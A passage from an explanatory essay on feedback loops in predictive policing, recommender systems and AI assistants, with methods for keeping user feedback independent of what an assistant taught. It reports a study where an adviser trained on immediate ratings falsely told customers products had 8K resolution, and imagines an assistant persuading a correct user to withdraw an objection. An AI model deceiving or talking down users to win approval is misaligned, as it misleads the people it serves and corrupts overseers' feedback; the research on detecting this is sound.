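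This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't immediately change who got arrested. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether arrests under the analysts were already biased. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial also didn't examine how patrols concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time, which is when a feedback loop would appear. Akpinar and colleagues describe the trial's researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

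*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measures how patrols affect crime data. In November 2019, an American police department serving more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes in its PredPol forecasts. The software kept calculating the old target areas, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri compared these hidden areas with similar ones that officers had seen before the change.

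Showing an area to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Calls about gunshots rose by a little over 0.5 per 1,000, more than their average of 0.49. Recorded traffic incidents may also have increased. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but did not clearly fall among Black people.

The direction of the loop therefore depends on the crime. A patrol that deters burglary lowers the area's future forecasts, so officers move on, while one that leads to more calls about gunshots raises the forecasts and brings officers back. PredPol used both kinds of record in this department. The gunshot calls may also be an outside signal that responds to the system, but both residents and officers can make such calls, and the data don't separate them. Jabri also had no records of where officers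 actually went.

### Clicks mix taste with exposure

A recommendation system has a similar problem with clicks. Suppose a site shows a cooking video 900 times and a history video 100 times. People click on the cooking video 10% of the time and on the history video 20% of the time. The cooking video gets 90 clicks and the history video gets 20, so a system that counts clicks will keep promoting the cooking video, even though people who see it are less likely to click. Dividing clicks by showings reveals the mistake, as the patrol correction does, if the site shows the history video often enough to measure its appeal.

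In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users with known tastes and trained recommendation systems on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. They call this mixing of users' tastes with the influence of recommendations algorithmic confounding. The users' choices became more alike without the users being any better off.

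Dividing by showings assumes that people's tastes stay the same, which may not be true. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, distinguishes filter bubbles, in which the system shows a narrower range of items, from echo chambers, in which repeated exposure changes the user's own interests. In the paper's mathematical model, interests can move arbitrarily far from where they started. Continually showing some items at random slows this down, as does steadily adding new items.

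The same distinction applies to the deposit deadline. A tenant who sees only the 30-day answer but still remembers reading 14 days in the lease is in a filter bubble and can object. If the tenant comes to believe the deadline is 30 days, they are in an echo chamber and have no reason to object.

### Testing the "Not interested" button

YouTube lets users reject a recommendation with buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel." Clicking one is a wordless rating rather than pushback, but researchers have directly tested whether the buttons work.

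*Does This Button Work?* (2022) reports a Mozilla experiment with more than 22,000 people who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups. In some groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one particular kind of feedback, and in a comparison group it sent nothing. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

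"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. Whichever control they used, users still received most of the unwanted recommendations for similar videos.

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. A rejection is also ambiguous. Someone who rejects a video about landlords may dislike the presenter, already know the material or never want to hear about housing again, and the button sends the same signal in each case.

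A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), used automated accounts instead of people and found a much larger effect. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations next to a video.

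The two results may differ because the automated accounts had a single obvious interest and repeatedly rejected it, while Mozilla's participants rejected a mixture of videos and otherwise used YouTube as usual. YouTube may also have changed its system between the tests. Consistent, repeated objections can evidently have an effect that occasional ones don't. But many people don't know they can object. In a survey of 300 American users by Liu and colleagues, 44% had not heard of the "Not interested" button.

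### Whether feeds narrow what people believe

The evidence that recommendation systems create echo chambers is mixed. Qiu and colleagues, whose lock-in model extends the idea to assistants, cite experiments, observational studies and simulations that found such effects. They also cite studies that found the opposite, and note that systematic reviews have been inconclusive.

A recommender system's influence is hard to separate from the user's own choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that first copied a real person's viewing history. Some accounts then continued with the videos the person chose, while others only followed recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan content, especially if the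 person they had copied watched a lot of it. For these viewers, their own choices contributed more to their partisan viewing than the algorithm did.

Changing what people see also doesn't always change what they think. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources during the 2020 American election. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

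In a more recent experiment that did find an effect, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). After ten days, the users' feelings toward the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't contradict the Facebook result, which came from changing how much people saw from their own side rather than how much hostility they saw.

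Showing people more variety is not a reliable remedy either. Li and colleagues cite a study in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased political polarization.

These experiments mostly measured single steps of a feedback loop and found small effects on attitudes or none. None followed a full loop, in which a system changes its users, learns from the changed users and then influences them again. Small effects could still build up over years, but these studies can't show whether they do.

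### What carries over to assistants

In the urn model, a small share of independent reports kept the patrols from concentrating entirely in one area. Independent pushback could have the same effect on an assistant if the developer can distinguish it from expectations users picked up from the assistant. Police can usually tell a resident's report from an officer's discovery because they record who filed it, but a chat log doesn't record where a user's expectation came from.

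Correcting for patrol frequency has the same difficulty. It requires knowing how often the system looked in each place, and a developer has only part of that information. The logs may show that an account received the 30-day answer last year, but not that the tenant then told a roommate, who now objects from an account with no history. How a developer might still weight feedback by exposure is a question of feedback design.

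Another difference is what people report. A burglary victim reports an event, and a crime forecast doesn't change their memory of it. Objections based on expectations that users copied from the assistant behave more like crimes that police discover than those that residents report, so giving these objections more weight strengthens the feedback loop.

Qiu and colleagues point out that recommendation systems adapt to each user, whereas developers mostly train language models on all users together. A feed might narrow thousands of people's views in different ways, but an assistant could give them all the same wrong deadline. Personalizing the assistant would shrink the echo chamber to a single user without removing it.

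The main advantage of an assistant over a recommendation system is that its users can explain their objections, which a "Not interested" button doesn't let them do. For example, a tenant can cite the statute to dispute an assistant's answer.

But as Li and colleagues note, a feed mostly selects and orders existing items, while an assistant can write a new explanation that answers the user's objection. They suggest that this could tighten the feedback loop, but present it as a hypothesis, not a measured effect. In a rough parallel from policing, Akpinar and colleagues mention documented cases of officers who discouraged victims from filing complaints. An assistant could discourage objections without anyone intending it. A tenant who remembers 14 days might object, read a plausible explanation of why landlords need 30, and write back, "OK, thanks." The developer would then have a record of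 a user who raised a correct objection and withdrew it.

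## Ways to keep user feedback independent of the assistant

### Asking for the user's view first

If the developer had asked that tenant for a best guess before showing the answer, "14 days" would be on record even if the tenant then accepted 30. First guesses also help the developer understand users who never object. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers collect first answers because they otherwise can't tell whether a person relied on the AI or already agreed with it. They can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, or measure how far people move toward it. A tenant who expects 14 days, reads 30 and settles on 22 has moved halfway.

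Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also make them defer to it less. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of "cognitive forcing", designs that interrupt quick judgments so that people think harder. The 199 participants tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI recognized that ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion. In the other two, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 48% of the time with these designs, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

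The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't show the effect of asking first on its own. The designs that reduced deference most also got the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much interruption can tire people and make them do worse.

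A newer trial made the first answer optional. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and another well-known brain teaser. One group could answer before opening prepared replies from ChatGPT, and almost everyone in it did, though these were paid volunteers. Their final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 49% for people who could open the replies immediately and 33% for people without them. They also opened about twice as many replies as the group with immediate access. A first guess therefore seems to make people more willing to consult an assistant, but the replies were always right, so the trial can't show whether guessing first helps people reject an error. Forcing has also failed in a study of 373 people cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), where three such designs didn't reduce the AI's influence on judgments about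 psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The user's guess can influence the assistant, too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 70 doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. Some doctors first wrote down three diagnoses and pasted them in with the case. The model was told to analyze the case independently before considering them, but in 48% of the sampled cases its supposedly independent list contained all three. When the model hadn't seen a doctor's diagnoses, its list for the same cases contained all three only 3% of the time. A product that asks for the user's guess first should therefore hide it from the model until the model has answered.

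Doctors scored 82% overall when they answered first and 85% when the AI did, which was not a significant difference. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, so having users answer first may lead to worse decisions when the AI is good.

Asking every user for a guess would be tiresome, and a sample is enough. With 100,000 deposit questions a year, asking one user in a hundred gives 1,000 guesses. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested a design that shows the AI's advice only if it differs from the user's first answer. This would spare many people a reply they don't need. But if a tenant copied 30 days from an assistant that still has the error, their answers will match, and the tenant will see nothing that might prompt a second look.

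Asking for the tenant's guess first keeps the current conversation from influencing it, but the method can't remove the influence of earlier ones. A tenant who learned from the assistant last year that the answer was 30 days will still type 30.

### Recording exposure and weighting feedback by it

To recognize such guesses, the developer needs a log of which accounts have received which answer, because asking users where they got an answer isn't reliable enough. Police can use patrol records in a similar way to correct crime data.

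Suppose the assistant wrongly says 30 days, and 1,000 users read the answer. The log shows that 900 of them have seen this answer before, and all 900 expect 30 days because of it. Of the other 100, 80 expect 14 days and 20 expect 30. The table shows which users object to the error and which object when it is corrected.

| Users | Number | Object to "30 days" | Object to "14 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
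| Have seen "30 days" before | 900 | 0 (0%) | 900 (100%) |
| Have not seen it | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 920 (92%) |

As in the two-answer model, the overall rates favor the wrong answer, but the rates among unexposed users favor the right one. Exposure weighting gives each of the 900 exposed users a weight of zero and each of the 100 unexposed users a weight of 10, so their 80 objections count as 800 out of 1,000. A less drastic version could still count exposed users who cite a source.

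The weighted figure is less precise. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and a 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. For the raw rate of 8% among 1,000 users, the margin is ±1.7 percentage points. For 80% among 100 users it is ±7.8 points, or a range of 72% to 88%. The raw rate is more precise, but mostly measures how many people have already seen the answer. The weighted rate is precise enough to tell 80% from 20%. The developer must base its margin on the 100 real people, though. Treating the weighted total as 1,000 people would shrink the margin to ±2.5 points without any new information.

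Unexposed users become scarce as more people use the assistant. If 99% of users have seen the answer, only 10 of the 1,000 are unexposed. If 8 of those 10 object, the formula gives 80% ± 25 points, which extends above 100%. A method better suited to small samples gives a range of 49% to 94%. Finding 100 unexposed users would take 10,000 users.

Unexposed users may also differ from everyone else. For example, the people who rarely opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot trusted AI less than the others. Suppose half of the 1,000 users are experienced renters and half are first-time renters, but 80 of the 100 unexposed users are experienced. If 76 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 first-time renters object, the unexposed rate is again 80%. Giving each kind of renter half of the weight lowers it to the average of 95% and 20%, or 57.5%. Half of the weight now rests on only 20 people, so the margin of error grows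 to about ±9 points. The developer can make this adjustment only for differences it has recorded.

The log also misses indirect exposure. If 30 of the 100 "unexposed" users got the "30 days" answer from a roommate or a forum, and the other 70 are right as often as before, the objection rate falls from 80% to 56%. A more complete log would catch some of these cases, but it would also record more of what each person has asked. Storing only a question category and a model version, and deleting both after a year or two, would reduce the privacy risk.

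### Comparison groups and the price of informing everyone

When the assistant starts answering a new kind of question, the developer could randomly pick 2% of the people who ask, record what they expect, and link them to the statute instead of answering. This group would remain unexposed to the assistant's answers to those questions. Because it was chosen at random, it should resemble the other users even in ways that the developer doesn't log.

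Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows why a comparison group without the AI matters. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate explanations and 27% with forcing. Forcing would look successful from those two figures alone, but people who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Even with forcing, then, the AI's errors often kept people from finding answers they could have worked out themselves.

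Researchers can also use a comparison group to measure how strongly an answer influences people when nobody recorded their first guesses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the change in people's decisions by the largest change possible. Suppose 80% of the comparison group expect 14 days, but only 16% of people who have read the answer "30 days" do. The answer has lowered that share by 64 percentage points out of a possible 80, so its influence is 80%.

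People in the comparison group go without an answer that is usually right. They can also ask another assistant or a neighbor, which makes them less independent. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would reduce this problem, but the developer would have far fewer units to compare.

Even a correct answer leaves fewer people who can check it independently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. In the theory, a model is trained on a sample of *n* people, and up to *m* of them change in response to its predictions. The theory gives an upper limit on how much worse the model could do on the whole population than on the sample. This limit rises with *m*/*n*, because people who have changed are a poorer guide to those who haven't.

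Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German labor records. An employment office might predict who will be out of work for a long time and send them to job training. If the training works, it changes the data for the next model. Of the 60,147 people in the records who had lost their jobs, 3% (1,816) changed in some recorded way within 14 days. The upper limit on the model's extra error was 0.30 in the units of its loss. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this, and the 3% who changed accounted for the other 0.29.

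These are worst-case limits, and the real error could be much smaller. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues describe, people in the sample confirm the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The proofs assume a loss with a single lowest point, which large language models don't have, so the numbers don't carry over to assistants, though the trade-off probably does.

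An employment office shouldn't stop helping people just to keep its data clean, and an assistant shouldn't withhold a deadline from most tenants for that reason. Rodemann and colleagues find that the model trained on the original data has the best guarantee, but that later, altered data are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond. Hardt's two-round method also estimates this. A developer could similarly keep a dated archive of what users expected before the assistant first answered a question. The developer would have to replace the archive whenever the law changed, and by then fewer people would be unexposed to the assistant.

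### Waiting for the outcome

A user who rates an answer at the end of a chat is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried collecting feedback after the outcome. They trained small language models as shopping advisers, with a larger model playing the customer. One adviser learned from the customer's immediate feedback, and the other from feedback given after the customer found out, in a simulation, whether the purchase met their needs. In one example, the adviser trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required.

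In a study with 200 people, participants then used one adviser or the other and rated it twice.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the first ratings alone, a developer would have thought the two advisers about equally good.

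In the deposit example, an assistant could ask the tenant in July when the money arrived and whether they had to go to court. Dates are more reliable than satisfaction scores, which depend on what the tenant expected. Learning the outcome might also make people's later objections more informative, since Shaw and Nave's participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they received payment and immediate feedback.

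Real outcomes arrive late, though, and many tenants won't report them. Tenants who had a dispute may be the most likely to respond. If landlords also learned the deadline from the assistant, payment dates won't reveal the error, but a court ruling still could.

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser said, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the customer. But simulation doesn't remove errors that the adviser and the simulator share. If both learned the mistaken 30-day deadline from the same forum posts, the simulator would have the landlord pay on day 28 and the tenant give a good rating.

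### Checking sources the assistant did not influence

For a single fact, an authoritative text such as a statute can serve the same purpose as the outside reference data in Wei and colleagues' model. A developer could list common questions that such texts answer, check the assistant's answers against them every few months, and store the relevant passage with the date of the check. Reviewers would then find some errors without waiting for anyone to object.

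Independence is harder to establish for other sources. A city's website might list 30 days because an employee used the assistant to draft the page. A copy archived before the assistant existed can't have this problem, but it may be out of date. Tracing the claim back to a law, a ruling or a measurement is safest, but it takes time and isn't possible for every question.

Users could also check the assistant's sources, if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. If a user asks about a deadline in the housing code, a link to the sentence that states it is therefore much more useful than a link to the whole code.

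Showing people the evidence before an AI's answer may not make them better at checking claims. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which 552 American adults practiced judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practiced with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims using evidence but no AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimate slightly favored the answer-first group, though this could be due to chance. The AI's answers during practice were always correct, so the trial doesn't show which order would better protect people from a wrong answer.

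### Explaining why an answer has changed

When the developer corrects 30 days to 14, they can also use the exposure log to identify which users to tell. The assistant could say, "Earlier versions of this assistant incorrectly gave the deadline as 30 days. The legal deadline is 14 days." The message should link to the statute and make clear whether the law has changed or the assistant was mistaken, because a tenant who moved out before a change in the law might have had a different deadline.

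Such a notice is meant for the 900 users in the example who would otherwise object to the right answer. If it persuades most of them, the remaining objections are more likely to come from people who have another source of information. The evidence that it would persuade them is indirect. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, replies that explicitly called a statement wrong changed English and German speakers' beliefs more reliably than hints did.

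But a notice could also make a bad change harder to detect. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust in an AI. If the developer had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, users who remembered the right one might trust a confident notice and not object. It would help to invite users to reply with their own source, and to send the notice to a random half of users a week early and compare the objections from the two halves.

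The product should display the notice itself instead of relying on the model to mention the change. Everett and colleagues instructed a customized GPT-4 to list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, but it left out this comparison in 10% of the cases in which the doctor answered first.

### An experiment to test the assumption

An experiment could test whether users' objections correct an assistant that has taught them an error. It needs questions about facts that changed recently, such as a museum's closing day, a sports record or the number of known moons of a planet. Some people will know the new answer, many will remember the old one, and believing the old answer for a week is unlikely to harm anyone. Deposit deadlines would be unsuitable because a wrong answer could cost a participant money.

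1. In the first session, half of the participants, chosen at random, state what they think each answer is and how confident they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used this step before showing AI advice. The other half skip it, since answering first may itself change how people react.
2. For each question, chance decides whether a participant sees the outdated answer, the current answer or no answer.
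3. A week later, participants say what they now expect. The assistant then gives either the outdated or the current answer, again at random, and they can reply however they like.
4. The researchers take copies of a small model that gives the outdated answers, retrain each copy on one group's feedback, and test whether its answers improve.

The group that saw no answer is essential because people may remember the old answer from before it changed. If 50% of that group expect the old answer after a week, compared with 75% of those who read it in the first session, the assistant accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

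The main test concerns people who first saw the outdated answer. If pushback works as developers hope, they will object more often when the assistant repeats that answer than when it corrects it. If copied expectations dominate, they will object more often to the correction. The researchers would need about 200 independent responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between objection rates of 20% and 10%, roughly the size of the differences Huang found in real chats. Three kinds of first session and two kinds of second session make six groups, so the study would need about 1,200 responses, or more if each person answers several questions.

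In the retraining step, some copies of the assistant should train on exposure-weighted feedback and others should train further without feedback. Each condition needs several copies so that one unusual training run doesn't determine the result. The test should also include questions whose answers haven't changed, to detect a model that has only learned to give in to pushback.

Participants should know what they are agreeing to. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) involved no deception, and the researchers could promise participants that. This experiment can't promise correct answers, but the consent form can say that some answers will be out of date and that the researchers will identify them at the end. Everett and colleagues, with approval from a university ethics board, obtained the doctors' consent and reminded them that the AI could make mistakes. A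 warning may make participants more alert than ordinary users, in which case the experiment would understate how much people copy.

The researchers also have a duty to correct what they have taught. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after every question. Doing that here would erase the expectations that the second session is meant to measure, so the researchers have to wait a week before correcting participants. The delay is defensible only because the questions are harmless.

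Everyone should receive the corrections on a fixed date, including people who drop out. In the health-claims trial, 78 of the 552 participants didn't return for the second session. Each person should get a list of the outdated answers they saw, with the current answers and sources, and a short message to forward to anyone they told. Because people can keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops advising them, the researchers should ask the questions again a few weeks later and correct anyone who still gives an outdated answer.
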